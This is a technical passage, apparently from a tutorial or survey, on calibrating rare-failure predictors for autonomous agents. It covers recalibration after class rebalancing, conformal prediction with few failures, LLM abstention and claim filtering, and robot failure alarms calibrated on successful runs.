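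Some software fits the line to the predicted probability instead of its log-odds. A line fitted this way can't reproduce the constant shift in log-odds that undersampling causes. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) show in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that Platt scaling was not designed to correct for undersampling. It may be suitable if it would also have calibrated the same model trained on all the data. Otherwise, they recommend fitting a smooth curve to the log-odds.

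Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts the held-out cases by score and starts with each case as its own group. Wherever a group has a higher failure rate than the next one up, it merges the two and averages their rates, until the rates never fall as the score rises. The resulting step function can fit a distortion of almost any shape.

Having few failures limits both methods. With 20 held-out failures in the running example, the 95% interval for the overall level of risk extends a factor of about 1.6 above and below the estimate. If the car has only 20 failures in total and engineers hold back 30% of the data, they have six failures for recalibration, and the factor rises to about 2.3. Cross-validation helps because it holds out each case in turn, so the engineers can fit the line to held-out predictions for every case.

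Isotonic regression needs more data because it is more flexible. With 20 failures, the step function it fits can have at most 21 levels, and every action that scores below the lowest held-out failure gets a probability of zero. About one in 21 future failures will also score below that point, and any such failure makes the log loss infinite.

Liu found that recalibrating after SMOTE improved calibration but could lower the AUROC. On average over five datasets and two kinds of tree ensemble, SMOTE raised the ECE from 0.052 to 0.061. Logistic scaling then lowered it to 0.021, and isotonic regression to 0.025. SMOTE also raised the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, but it fell to 0.848 after logistic scaling, partly because the recalibration used 30% of the training data. Liu didn't recalibrate a model trained on the original data, so the experiment doesn't show that SMOTE contributed anything to the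 final result.

### Logistic regression with few failures

Logistic regression can give biased estimates when failures are few, even without rebalancing. Gary King and Langche Zeng drew attention to this problem in 2001 in research on wars and other rare political events. When a single failure rate is estimated from about k failures by maximum likelihood, the usual method, the estimated log-odds are too low by about 1/(2k) on average. That makes the odds about 2.5% too low with 20 failures and 10% too low with five. The standard errors are about 22% and 45%, so chance matters much more than bias when estimating a single rate. Bias matters more with many features, because the coefficients tend to be too large and the predictions too extreme.

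The bias depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on their share. It is about as large with twenty failures in a million actions as with twenty in 10,000, and discarding successes does not reduce it.

David Firth's method, from 1993, removes most of the bias by adding a term to the log-likelihood:

log-likelihood + ½ ln |I|,

where |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data determine the coefficients. For a single rate, this amounts to adding half a failure and half a success to the data. A region with no failures in 100 actions gets an estimate of 0.5% instead of zero. However, a region with two failures gets an estimate about 25% above its observed rate, so the method can make predictions too high on average. Refitting the intercept afterwards corrects the average.

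Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls them towards zero. Engineers usually choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation, but with 20 failures and ten folds, each fold tests it on only two failures.

Either penalty also keeps the coefficients finite when some combination of features perfectly separates the failures from the successes, a case where maximum likelihood has no finite solution. Undersampling makes perfect separation much more likely. In one of van den Goorbergh and colleagues' scenarios, undersampling left about 25 events and 25 non-events to fit 24 features. With so few cases, perfect separation would happen about half the time even with random labels. Ordinary logistic regression failed to converge in that scenario, but ridge regression converged.

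### Does rebalancing improve the ranking?

Recalibrating a rebalanced model is worthwhile only if rebalancing made the model better at telling failures from successes. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found no such benefit for logistic regression. They varied the prevalence, the number of features and the size of the training set over 24 scenarios, with 2,000 simulated training sets in each. The median AUROC was never higher with rebalancing than without it, and it was often lower after undersampling. Refitting the intercept on the original training data corrected the overall level of the predicted probabilities in nearly every scenario, but the resulting models were no better than those trained without rebalancing.

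In *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025) extended the test to flexible models, with 18 scenarios and 30 combinations of model and rebalancing method. The table gives the median AUROC and calibration slope for data with eight features and about 36 events among 1,797 cases (2% prevalence). A support vector machine separates the classes with a boundary that can curve.

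| Model | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.84 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.14 | 0.80 / 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 1.18 | 0.81 / 0.53 | 0.80 / 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.79 / 0.52 | 0.76 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.22 |

A slope of 0.25 is a severe error, because when XGBoost's predicted odds for two cases differ by a factor of 10,000, the true odds differ by a factor of only about ten. Carriero and colleagues recalibrated only the intercept, which corrected the average prediction but left the slopes unchanged. Their conclusion that recalibration can't always repair the damage therefore applies to intercept-only recalibration. Given enough events, fitting b as well would have corrected the slope, but it would not have raised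 XGBoost's lower AUROC.

Undersampling clearly improved the ranking of the support vector machine and the random forest and brought their slopes closer to 1. Neither clearly beat logistic regression on the original data, though the simulated data suited logistic regression. In a further test on intensive-care patients, of whom 17% died within 90 days, every rebalanced model overestimated the risk of death.

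Liu found that undersampling did the most damage to tree ensembles. On a dataset with only 34 cases of the rare class among 2,417, it raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu blames the tiny training set of about 50 cases, because another balanced sample of the same size gave 0.397. But both samples also had the wrong prevalence, so comparing them can't separate its effect from that of sample size. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would predict 50% for every case and have an ECE of about 0.49, so the wrong prevalence alone could explain the error.

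Class weights raised the average ECE in Liu's tests only from 0.052 to 0.058. This small increase seems to contradict the derivation above, in which class weights multiply the odds. For the random forest, a likely explanation is that its trees keep splitting the data until each final group contains only failures or only successes. Weights can't change the failure rate in such a group, which is already 100% or 0%. Logistic regression and shallow trees probably don't have the same protection.

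Most research on SMOTE could not have detected this damage. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 empirical studies, nearly all of which proposed new methods, and none reported a calibration measure. They also tested six kinds of model on each of 106 datasets. SMOTE worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636 dataset-model pairs and improved the AUROC in only about half (49.7%).

Many published gains may also come from leakage. If engineers repeat or interpolate failures before they split the data, near-copies of the same failure end up in both the training set and the test set. Intharah and colleagues read 110 applied papers in full and found that 46 had rebalanced the data before splitting it. They also cite a review of more than 20 studies that predicted premature birth. The studies' near-perfect scores fell sharply when the reviewers split the data before rebalancing it.

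### Moving the threshold instead

Rebalancing is easiest to justify when an agent needs only a yes-or-no decision. A model trained on the original data may never predict more than a 50% chance of failure, so with the usual 50% cut-off the agent would never ask for help. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations with a 1% prevalence, models trained on the original data had a median sensitivity of zero at that cut-off.

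Lowering the cut-off solves the same problem without changing the probabilities. Since the prevalence correction preserves the ranking, a cut-off of 50% after balancing selects the same actions as a cut-off of 0.2% on the original scale, provided both models have learned the right probabilities. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues confirmed this with data on ovarian tumours, about 20% of them malignant. At a cut-off of 50%, models trained on the original data found about 30% of the cancers. Lowering the cut-off to 19.2%, or rebalancing and keeping it at 50%, gave sensitivities of 69–75% and specificities of 74–78%.

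Rebalancing can also change the cut-off for asking for help unintentionally. A 50% cut-off on the balanced scale corresponds to a 0.2% chance of failure, which makes sense only if a failure is about 500 times as bad as an unnecessary question. If a failure is 100 times as bad, the cut-off should be 1%, which corresponds to 83% on the balanced scale.

*To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022) compared the two approaches on 73 datasets with seven kinds of model. With the cut-off fixed at 50%, rebalancing considerably raised the F1 scores of all seven. With the cut-off tuned on validation data, rebalancing helped only a simple neural network and a support vector machine, which had no cut-off to tune because it gave only yes-or-no answers. In Intharah and colleagues' tests with random forests and gradient boosting, a tuned cut-off without rebalancing beat SMOTE even on G-mean,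 a score that combines sensitivity and specificity and tends to favour rebalancing.

Weaker models sometimes rank cases better after rebalancing. Elor and Averbuch-Elor found higher AUROCs for decision trees, support vector machines and simple neural networks, but not for XGBoost or CatBoost, another gradient-boosting program. Even with rebalancing, the weaker models did worse than XGBoost and CatBoost did without it. An engineer who has to use a simple model, perhaps because it must run on a robot's own hardware, may still benefit from rebalancing.

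Undersampling can also make sense when successes are so numerous that training on all of them is slow. Andersen and colleagues trained a random forest to predict low blood sugar from 3.7 million readings, of which 1.85% were low. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 and its calibration slope from 0.11 to 0.56, but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. They didn't try recalibrating the model, though tens of thousands of low readings would have been plenty of data for it.

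Engineers searching for new failures may not need probabilities. If reviewers have time to inspect 100 actions, they need the 100 most suspicious ones, in any order. The AUROC can be misleading here because it depends on the whole ranking. Precision among the highest scores matters more, and the area under the precision–recall curve reflects it better. For the blood-sugar model, undersampling lowered that area from 0.22 to 0.19 even as the AUROC rose. In Intharah and colleagues' comparison, SMOTE improved the area in only 34.3% of pairs.

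## Conformal prediction and the coverage of rare failures

Recalibration makes a failure model's probabilities more accurate on average, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will warn the agent of any particular share of its failures. Conformal prediction can guarantee this even if the model is poor. It replaces the model's single answer with a prediction set, which may contain "fine", "failure", both or neither, and it limits how often the true label is missing from the set. The usual guarantee is almost useless when failures are rare. A stricter one applies the limit to failures separately, but it needs more held-out failures than many agents have produced.

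### From scores to prediction sets

In split conformal prediction, engineers train the failure model on one part of the data and hold back n labelled cases. Each held-out case gets a score that is high if the model gave its true label a low probability:

s = 1 − predicted probability of the true label.

The engineers sort these scores from lowest to highest. If they will accept an error rate of α, the threshold q is the score at position

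k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For a new action, they work out the score that each label would have, and the prediction set contains every label that scores q or less. Then

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label, so α = 5% guarantees at least 95% coverage.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the held-out cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions among all the scores, so its chance of being one of the lowest k is at least k / (n + 1). This argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so a poor model makes the sets less informative but they still contain the true label at the guaranteed rate.

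Exchangeability fails if the car moves to a city with more large white vehicles. *COFT* (2026), which presents a method for making language models' reasoning fairer, bounds the resulting loss of coverage. If no kind of case is more than ρ times as common in use as in the held-out data, coverage is at least 1 − ρα. When large white vehicles go from 1% of the driving to 5%, ρ is 5, and the guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to 75%.

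### A 95% guarantee that misses every failure

Coverage is an average over all cases, and 99.8% of the car's actions succeed. A model that predicts a 0.2% chance of failure for every action gives each success a score of 0.002 and each failure a score of 0.998. With a 95% target, the threshold is 0.002 and every set contains only "fine". Coverage is 99.8%, above the target, but none of the sets for the 20 failures includes the true outcome.

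A model whose estimates match the true regional rates does better only by accident. With a 95% target, its threshold is about 0.001, the score of a success away from white vehicles. Beside a white vehicle, both labels score higher than that, so the set is empty, and engineers could treat an empty set as a reason to ask for help. If they raise the target to 99.5%, the threshold rises to 0.1 and the sets beside white vehicles also contain only "fine", which removes the only warning.

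Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, write the trade-off as an equation. When overall coverage exactly meets the target,

target − coverage of failures = (successes / failures) × (coverage of successes − target).

The car succeeds 499 times for every failure, so its prediction sets can meet a 95% coverage target overall without covering any failures, as long as they cover 95.19% of successes.

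They measured the effect in drug discovery, where chemists use models to pick compounds for laboratory tests. The table shows results for a random forest with a 90% target, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

| Task | Share of rare class | Rare-class coverage, one threshold | Rare-class coverage, separate thresholds | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibiting the enzyme BACE | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
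| Failing to cross the blood–brain barrier | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Triggering a cellular stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| Failing clinical trials through toxicity | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

The usual checks did not reveal a problem. On the blood–brain barrier task, overall coverage was 90.2%. The model gave a single label to 95% of compounds, and 89.7% of those labels were right. For compounds in the rare class, only 58.4% of the single labels were right. A graph neural network and a chemical language model had a similar problem, covering 63.3% and 72.4% of the rare class.

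Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov also present their equation as a prediction, since it gives 63.6% for this task against a measured 64.8%. However, one of its inputs is the common class's coverage in the same test, so the agreement follows mostly from the arithmetic. The equation explains why imbalance magnifies the shortfall, but it can't forecast the shortfall before a test.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, found the same pattern on 15 datasets with seven kinds of model. With one threshold and a 90% target, average coverage of the rare class was 30.5%. Separate thresholds raised it to 92.2%. They also raised gradient boosting's coverage of air-pressure system failures in Scania trucks, which make up 1.7% of the records, from 0.8% to 89.8%. The rarest class in the study, card fraud, is 0.17% of transactions,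 close to the car's failure rate. But that dataset has about 480 frauds among its 284,807 transactions, so it doesn't test what happens when there are only a few failures.

### Setting a threshold from failures alone

Class-conditional conformal prediction, also called Mondrian, applies the same steps to each class separately. The engineers sort the scores of the held-out failures and take a threshold for the label "failure" from those alone, then do the same for "fine" with the held-out successes. The guarantee becomes

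P(the set contains "failure" | the action fails) ≥ 1 − α.

If the agent asks for help whenever its prediction set contains "failure", this guarantee applies to its sensitivity, the share of failures on which it asks for help. The guarantee still holds if failures become more or less common, provided that the distribution of the model's scores on failures stays the same.

The position k can't be larger than the number of held-out failures n, which sets a minimum:

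(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n

α(n + 1) ≥ 1

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

With fewer failures there is no valid threshold, and the only way to keep the guarantee is to put "failure" in every set.

| Coverage of failures | Minimum held-out failures | Actions to review to find them, at 0.2% | Held-out failures for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 4,500 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 9,500 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 49,500 | 299 |

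The last column is included because the guarantee is an average over all the held-out samples the engineers might have drawn, and the threshold from one small sample can have coverage below c. At these small counts, the threshold is the highest score among the n held-out failures. If the scores have no ties, the chance that its true coverage falls below c is cⁿ. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three times as many failures as the minimum, as in the rule of three.

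If engineers hold out half of the car's 20 failures, those ten are only enough to guarantee 90% coverage. Even then, there is a 35% chance that true coverage is below 90% and an 11% chance that it is below 80%. A 95% guarantee would require holding out 19 failures, which would leave one to train on.

The guarantee can also be useless in practice. Half of the car's failures happen away from white vehicles, where the model that predicts the regional rates gives every action the same 0.1% chance of failure. The ten held-out failures will almost certainly include one of these, so the threshold will include "failure" in every prediction set and the car will ask for help on every action. No threshold could separate those failures from the 9,890 successes around them, because the model gives them all the same probability.

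Singh and colleagues' models ranked cases better than that, but separate thresholds still raised the share of cases that needed human review from 12.5% to 38.3%. Singh and colleagues weight a missed case ten times as heavily as a false alarm. In their summary table, the average loss per case, measured in false alarms, is 0.143 with separate thresholds and 0.340 with a cut-off tuned to these weights. The table appears to give reviews no weight. If a review counts half as much as a false alarm, reviews add 0.19 to the loss with separate thresholds, and the advantage nearly disappears. Singh and colleagues report a 39% reduction in loss at that weight, which is hard to reconcile with their averages.

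Recalibrating the model first doesn't reduce the number of reviews, because a class-specific threshold depends only on how the model ranks cases. For gradient boosting, logistic scaling left the review rate almost unchanged, at 34.4% compared with 34.3%. Isotonic regression raised it to 46.0%, probably because it gives many cases the same score, and cases with the same score all fall on the same side of the threshold.

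### Coverage within a failure region

A coverage guarantee for failures as a class may still leave a particular failure region unprotected. If two of the car's 20 failures happened beside stopped school buses, the sets could miss both and still cover 90% of failures. The drug-discovery errors were also concentrated in one region. On one split of the blood–brain barrier data, the single-threshold method was confidently wrong about 9 of the 13 rare-class compounds built around a plain benzene ring, and about none of those with complex fused rings. Benzene rings are common in both classes, so they do little to help the model distinguish them, and it predicts the more frequent label.

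Engineers can also set a separate threshold for each region, but each region then needs the minimum number of failures. The car has failed ten times beside large white vehicles, so a 90% guarantee for that region would use nine of those failures and leave one for training. Engineers must also choose the regions in advance, as in calibration checks.

### Borrowing from other classes

Several methods try to maintain coverage of rare classes with less data. Their developers tested them mainly on image classifiers with 100 or more classes. For an agent, the classes would be kinds of failure, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance.

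Clustered conformal prediction groups classes whose scores have similar distributions and sets one threshold per group. Its coverage guarantee holds for each group as a whole rather than for each class. The method needs some held-out cases from a class to assign it to a group, and a class with none gets a threshold computed from all classes together.

*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (Liu, Huang and Ong, 2025) keeps a single threshold but adds a penalty to the score of a common class when the model ranks it low. Common classes then drop out of the sets more often, and the threshold rises to keep overall coverage on target, so the sets include rare classes more often. On an imbalanced version of ImageNet, this cut the coverage gap between common and rare classes from 2.18 to 1.11 percentage points and made the sets slightly smaller. The method guarantees only overall coverage,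 and it is designed for long lists of labels. In the paper's worked example, the penalty starts at the third-ranked label, so it would change nothing for a model that chooses between "fine" and "failure".

*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) sets thresholds for classes that have no held-out cases. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class, and classes with similar weights are easy to confuse. The method learns how these weights relate to the threshold a class needs, using the classes that have held-out cases. It then applies about a tenth of the predicted adjustment, because a large error on a single class would outweigh many small improvements.

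An experiment on ImageNet deleted the held-out cases for 300 of the 1,000 classes and compared methods at the same average set size. The proposed method raised coverage of the worst-covered class by 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 11.0. Setting thresholds with the test labels would have raised it by 14.0 points. Six of the eight rival methods changed nothing, but simply grouping classes with similar weights raised coverage by 5.4 points, too close to the proposed method's result to tell the two apart. The proposed method's gain disappeared when the coverage target was 99%.

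The method gives up any guarantee for the classes without held-out data, which no method could provide. The test was also easier than real use, because the classifier had trained on plenty of images from those 300 classes. When Octadion and colleagues distorted the weights by as much as those of truly rare plant species differ, the gain turned into a loss of 1.4 points. A kind of failure that nobody has labelled has no weights to learn from. Octadion and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 35 test cases per class, even thresholds set with the test labels showed no measurable improvement, and the car has only 20 failures of all kinds combined.

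Engineers who can retrain the model can also penalise large prediction sets during training, with a separate penalty learned for each class. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) does this and produces smaller sets for rare classes. Unlike standard conformal prediction, the method can't simply be added to a finished model, and its formal guarantee is still for coverage overall, not for each class. Robot engineers can also avoid the shortage of failure data by calibrating an alarm on successful runs, which limits false alarms but not missed failures.

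### Letting a language model decline to answer

A language model can fail by degrees, for example by filling in some fields of a form wrongly. Conformal risk control extends the guarantee from missing labels to losses of this kind. As *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises it, the method controls the expected value of a loss that only rises or only falls as the threshold moves. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, engineers choose the least cautious threshold that satisfies

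n/(n + 1) × average held-out loss + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Even if the held-out loss is zero, the second term requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, the same minimum as before.

When a model may decline to answer, engineers usually want to limit the error rate among the questions it does answer. That rate doesn't have to fall steadily as the model becomes more selective, so researchers use an upper confidence limit instead. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts with the strictest confidence threshold and loosens it for as long as

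average loss on answered cases + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) ≤ α,

where n is the number of answered held-out cases and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With α and δ both at 10%, this takes 150 answered cases even if none contains an error. An exact binomial limit would need only 22, and Kotte also tests two tighter limits that take the spread of the losses into account.

Kotte derives the least a model must abstain, however good its confidence scores are. Suppose it would be wrong on a share μ of all questions and answers a share p of them. In the best case, every question it declines is one it would have got wrong, so

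μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

share declined = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

A model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 24% when extracting names from news text. To reduce that loss to 10%, it must decline at least 15.6% of the texts. On an open-ended question-answering set where the average model was wrong 80% of the time, reaching 10% would require declining at least 78% of the questions.

Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, using six open-weight models. The best of the three limits could certify a threshold for only 80, mostly because the models made too many errors. None of those 80 exceeded its target on test data from the same source. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and used the threshold on another, 14 of 16 trials missed the target.

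A threshold that controls the average error rate can also leave some users with far more errors than others. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on school science questions with a 10% error limit. When the mix of easy and hard questions changed, a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Their remedy sets separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions. With an unchanged mix, it reduced the error rate of the model Qwen3-4B from 7.0% to 1.8% and stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but the model answered only 47.8% of the questions, down from 84.9%.

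Salem and colleagues ignore groups with fewer than 30 held-out questions, which is still a low minimum. To keep five groups within the budget at once with 95% confidence, they allow each group a 1% chance of error. Each group then needs at least 44 answered questions, and more if any of the answers are wrong.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Instead of declining to answer, a model can remove the parts of an answer that are most likely to be false. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, examine this approach for models that answer from reference documents. A program splits each answer into separate claims, and a second model scores how well the documents support each one. For every held-out question, engineers find the lowest cut-off above which all remaining claims are true. If an answer has a true claim with a score of 0.9, a false one at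 0.7 and a true one at 0.4, the cut-off is 0.7 and only the first claim survives. Sorting these cut-offs and taking the one at position k gives the threshold for new answers, and then

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets produced many empty answers and removed many true claims. Using a larger language model to score the claims didn't reliably help. On biographies, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another did as well or better with less than a hundredth of the computation. Deleting claims also can't add anything missing from the original answer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes shifting the model's sampling towards reliable and useful answers instead of cutting claims afterwards.

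### Changed prompts and wrong labels

Language models rarely stay in the conditions in which engineers calibrated them. A change of prompts can void the coverage guarantee, though Salem and colleagues report that recalibrating the thresholds can restore it. Some changes reduce coverage only slightly. In *COFT*, which had a target of 90%, coverage was 91% on familiar prompts, 88% on prompts in a different style and 87% on new topics. These results fit the bound given earlier, which for shifts of these sizes allows coverage to fall to 87% for the different style and 86% for the new topics.

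Changing the model's settings also voids the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that a different sampling temperature or numerical precision may raise coverage, lower it or hardly affect it, so engineers can't assume that coverage will stay at or above its target. For claim filtering, Chen and colleagues calibrated on 50 claims written by GPT-4 and applied the threshold to answers from a smaller model. The share of answers without false claims fell below target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the held-out data brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

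Wrong labels in the held-out data can be harmless or dangerous, depending on their direction. *SCOPE* (2026) lets LLM judges abstain when they compare two answers. When up to 20% of the human labels used for calibration were flipped at random, the error rate among accepted verdicts stayed below the 10% limit. Random flips make a judge look less accurate than it is, so the method accepts fewer verdicts. With 20% flipped, it accepted almost none for many combinations of judge and benchmark.

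Labels for rare failures are unlikely to be wrong at random. If reviewers mistake some successes for failures, those cases will have high scores and raise the threshold until almost every prediction set includes "failure". Missed failures are worse because they lower coverage undetected. If reviewers miss 30% of failures, and these are also hard for the failure model to detect, sets that cover 90% of the labelled failures may cover only 63% of all failures.

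Conformal prediction can at least show when a judge's scores are uninformative. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), prediction sets for four judges' scores on four criteria all met their 90% coverage target, but the sets for fluency and consistency contained between 4.47 and 4.99 scores on average, almost the entire scale.

### When errors are already rare

Conformal risk control has the same weakness with rare errors as ordinary conformal prediction. In Kotte's tests, models extracting data into a fixed format had an average loss of only 3.3%, and the method certified them with no abstention. An agent that fails in 0.2% of its actions would likewise meet a 5% limit without ever asking for help. Claim filtering would delete nothing if 99.8% of answers were already free of false claims and the target were 95%.

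A stricter limit would make the car ask for help in some situations, but certifying it takes far more data. By asking for help beside large white vehicles, the car could halve the failure rate of its remaining actions to about 0.1%. Certifying a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 of those actions without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 3,000 actions contain three failures on average, and there is only a 5% chance that they contain none. Reviewing more actions wouldn't help, because the true rate is no lower than the limit. Engineers could instead limit the share of failures in which the car didn't ask for help. Only failures count toward that share, so the engineers would again need at least nine held-out failures for a 10% limit and 99 for a 1% limit.

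## Failure alarms calibrated on successful runs

Engineers who have no recorded failures can still set an alarm that warns when a robot's current attempt is going wrong. They need a score that tends to rise in unusual situations, and some successful runs to show how high it rises when nothing is wrong. A threshold set from those runs limits how often the alarm goes off during runs that would have succeeded, but not how many failures it misses.

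### One number per run

The monitor computes a score r_t at every time step t of a run. For each of N successful runs, the engineers keep only the highest score,

M = max over t of r_t.

They sort the N maxima from lowest to highest, and the threshold λ is the one at position

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

In use, the alarm goes off as soon as r_t exceeds λ. If the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, then

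P(any alarm during a successful run) ≤ α.

This is split conformal prediction with each run treated as one case, so N must again be at least 1/α − 1. Scores within a run can be strongly correlated without affecting the guarantee, because each run contributes only one number.

Engineers use each run's maximum score because the alarm can go off at any step. If they instead set λ so that 5% of the individual scores in successful runs exceeded it, a successful run of 50 steps with independent scores would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Correlation between steps lowers that chance, but seldom to 5%.

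### Nineteen successful runs of a surgical robot

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) calibrated alarms for a surgical robot on four practice tasks: picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a shunt on real hardware. For each task they set α to 5% and used 19 successful runs, the fewest that allow this α. Since k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima.

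Like other conformal limits, the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 19 runs, if the maxima have no ties,

P(true false-alarm rate > x) = (1 − x)¹⁹.

The true rate has a 38% chance of being above 5%, and one calibration set in ten will have a true rate above about 11%. With 199 runs, one set in ten would have a true rate above about 7%.

A threshold set by the largest of 19 values also depends heavily on correct labels. If a supervisor mistakes a failed run for a successful one, the failed run's high score may become the threshold. The limit on false alarms would still hold, but the alarm would miss more failures. If 5% of the supposedly successful runs were really failures, there would be a 62% chance that the 19 included at least one.

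### Same guarantee, very different detection rates

The score in the surgical study comes from a world model, a network that learns from successful demonstrations what the camera usually shows after a given series of images and commanded movements. The score is high when the next image is unusual by that standard. Huang and colleagues tested it on 320 failed and 80 successful runs and calibrated several other scores in the same way:

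| Score | Camera | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| World model without the commanded movements | Wrist | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Novelty of the camera image and robot position | Wrist | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| World model | Fixed | 46.2% | 0% |
| Disagreement among three copies of the policy | Both | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Spread of the world model's predictions | Wrist | 4.1% | 0% |

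All six kept false alarms below 5% in this test, but their detection rates ranged from 4% to 96%. A random score would have the same guarantee on false alarms.

The two cameras differ so much because many failures happen at the tip of the instrument, which the wrist camera sees up close. The car in the running example has a similar problem, because a score computed from its own representation would be no higher beside an ambulance than beside a delivery van. Calibration can't fix this, but a score that used a siren detector might.

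Most of the failures in the surgical test were also artificial. The researchers caused 230 of them, for example by forcing the gripper open or covering the image with simulated blood. The wrist-camera alarm caught 98.7% of these, but only 87.8% of the 90 failures that the robot's policy produced without interference. It went off an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began, which may be too late to prevent harm. The main result was slightly better than the average over four random seeds for training the world model, which was 93.4% for detection and 4.7% for false alarms.

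Four-fifths of the test runs were failures, so nearly every alarm was correct. If an agent failed in only 0.2% of its runs, an alarm with the same detection and false-alarm rates would go off in about 269 of 10,000 runs, and only 19 of those would be failures. An alarm therefore doesn't mean that failure is likely, and turning it into a probability would still require recorded failures.

### A threshold that changes over time

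Scores often follow a pattern during a task, perhaps rising whenever the robot grasps something. A constant threshold has to be above the highest normal peak, so it can miss a smaller rise at a moment when the score is usually low. FAIL-Detect, the system that Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, uses a threshold that varies with time instead. The engineers divide the successful runs into two groups. From one group they calculate the average score μ(t) at each time step and a scale s(t), which can be wider at moments when normal scores vary more. For each run in the other group they calculate its largest deviation,

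D = max over t of (r_t − μ(t)) / s(t).

They then take the conformal threshold h from these deviations, exactly as they would from the maxima, and the alarm goes off when

r_t > μ(t) + h × s(t).

Each run in the second group again contributes one number, so the same limit on false alarms applies. However, only runs in this group count towards the minimum of 19.

For one kind of policy, Xu and colleagues calibrated on 747 to 989 successful simulated runs per task, in tasks such as placing a square nut on a peg. The second group had 12 to 23 runs on real robots that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. Only the thresholds based on 23 runs had enough data to guarantee a 5% limit on false alarms, since the others used 18 or fewer. With 12 runs, even a threshold set at the largest deviation guarantees only a 7.7% limit.

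The best scores had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. If exactly 5% of successful runs raised false alarms, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean detecting 57% of failures. These averages take the best of several scores in each setting, so an engineer who had to choose one score in advance would probably do worse.

Whether a varying threshold helps depends on the score. In the surgical study, it lowered detection with the wrist camera from 95.6% to 87.5% and raised it with the fixed camera from 46.2% to 50.6%. The benefit was clearer for STAC, a monitor from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026). STAC checks whether a robot's successive plans agree where they overlap in time, and adds up the disagreement over the whole run. When Xu and colleagues tested it on the nut task, a constant threshold detected failures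 after 352 steps on average, although a successful run took only 151. A varying threshold reduced the average detection time to 119 steps.

The long delay suggests that a constant threshold on a running total mostly detects that the robot is taking too long, which a simple time limit would also detect. Failed runs often continue until time runs out, so even an uninformative score has more chances to cross a threshold in them. Comparing an alarm with a time limit would show how much its score improves detection.

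### Earlier warnings without a guarantee

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, an alarm that goes off only when two scores are both high. One measures how unfamiliar the robot's recent observations are. The other measures how widely next movements sampled from the policy are scattered over different options. If each score has its own conformal threshold that limits false alarms to a rate of α, requiring both keeps the combined rate at or below α, because both thresholds must be crossed for the alarm to go off. An alarm that went off when either score was high could have a false-alarm rate of up to 2α.

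The researchers tested three kinds of threshold on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table. They averaged the results over ten target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%:

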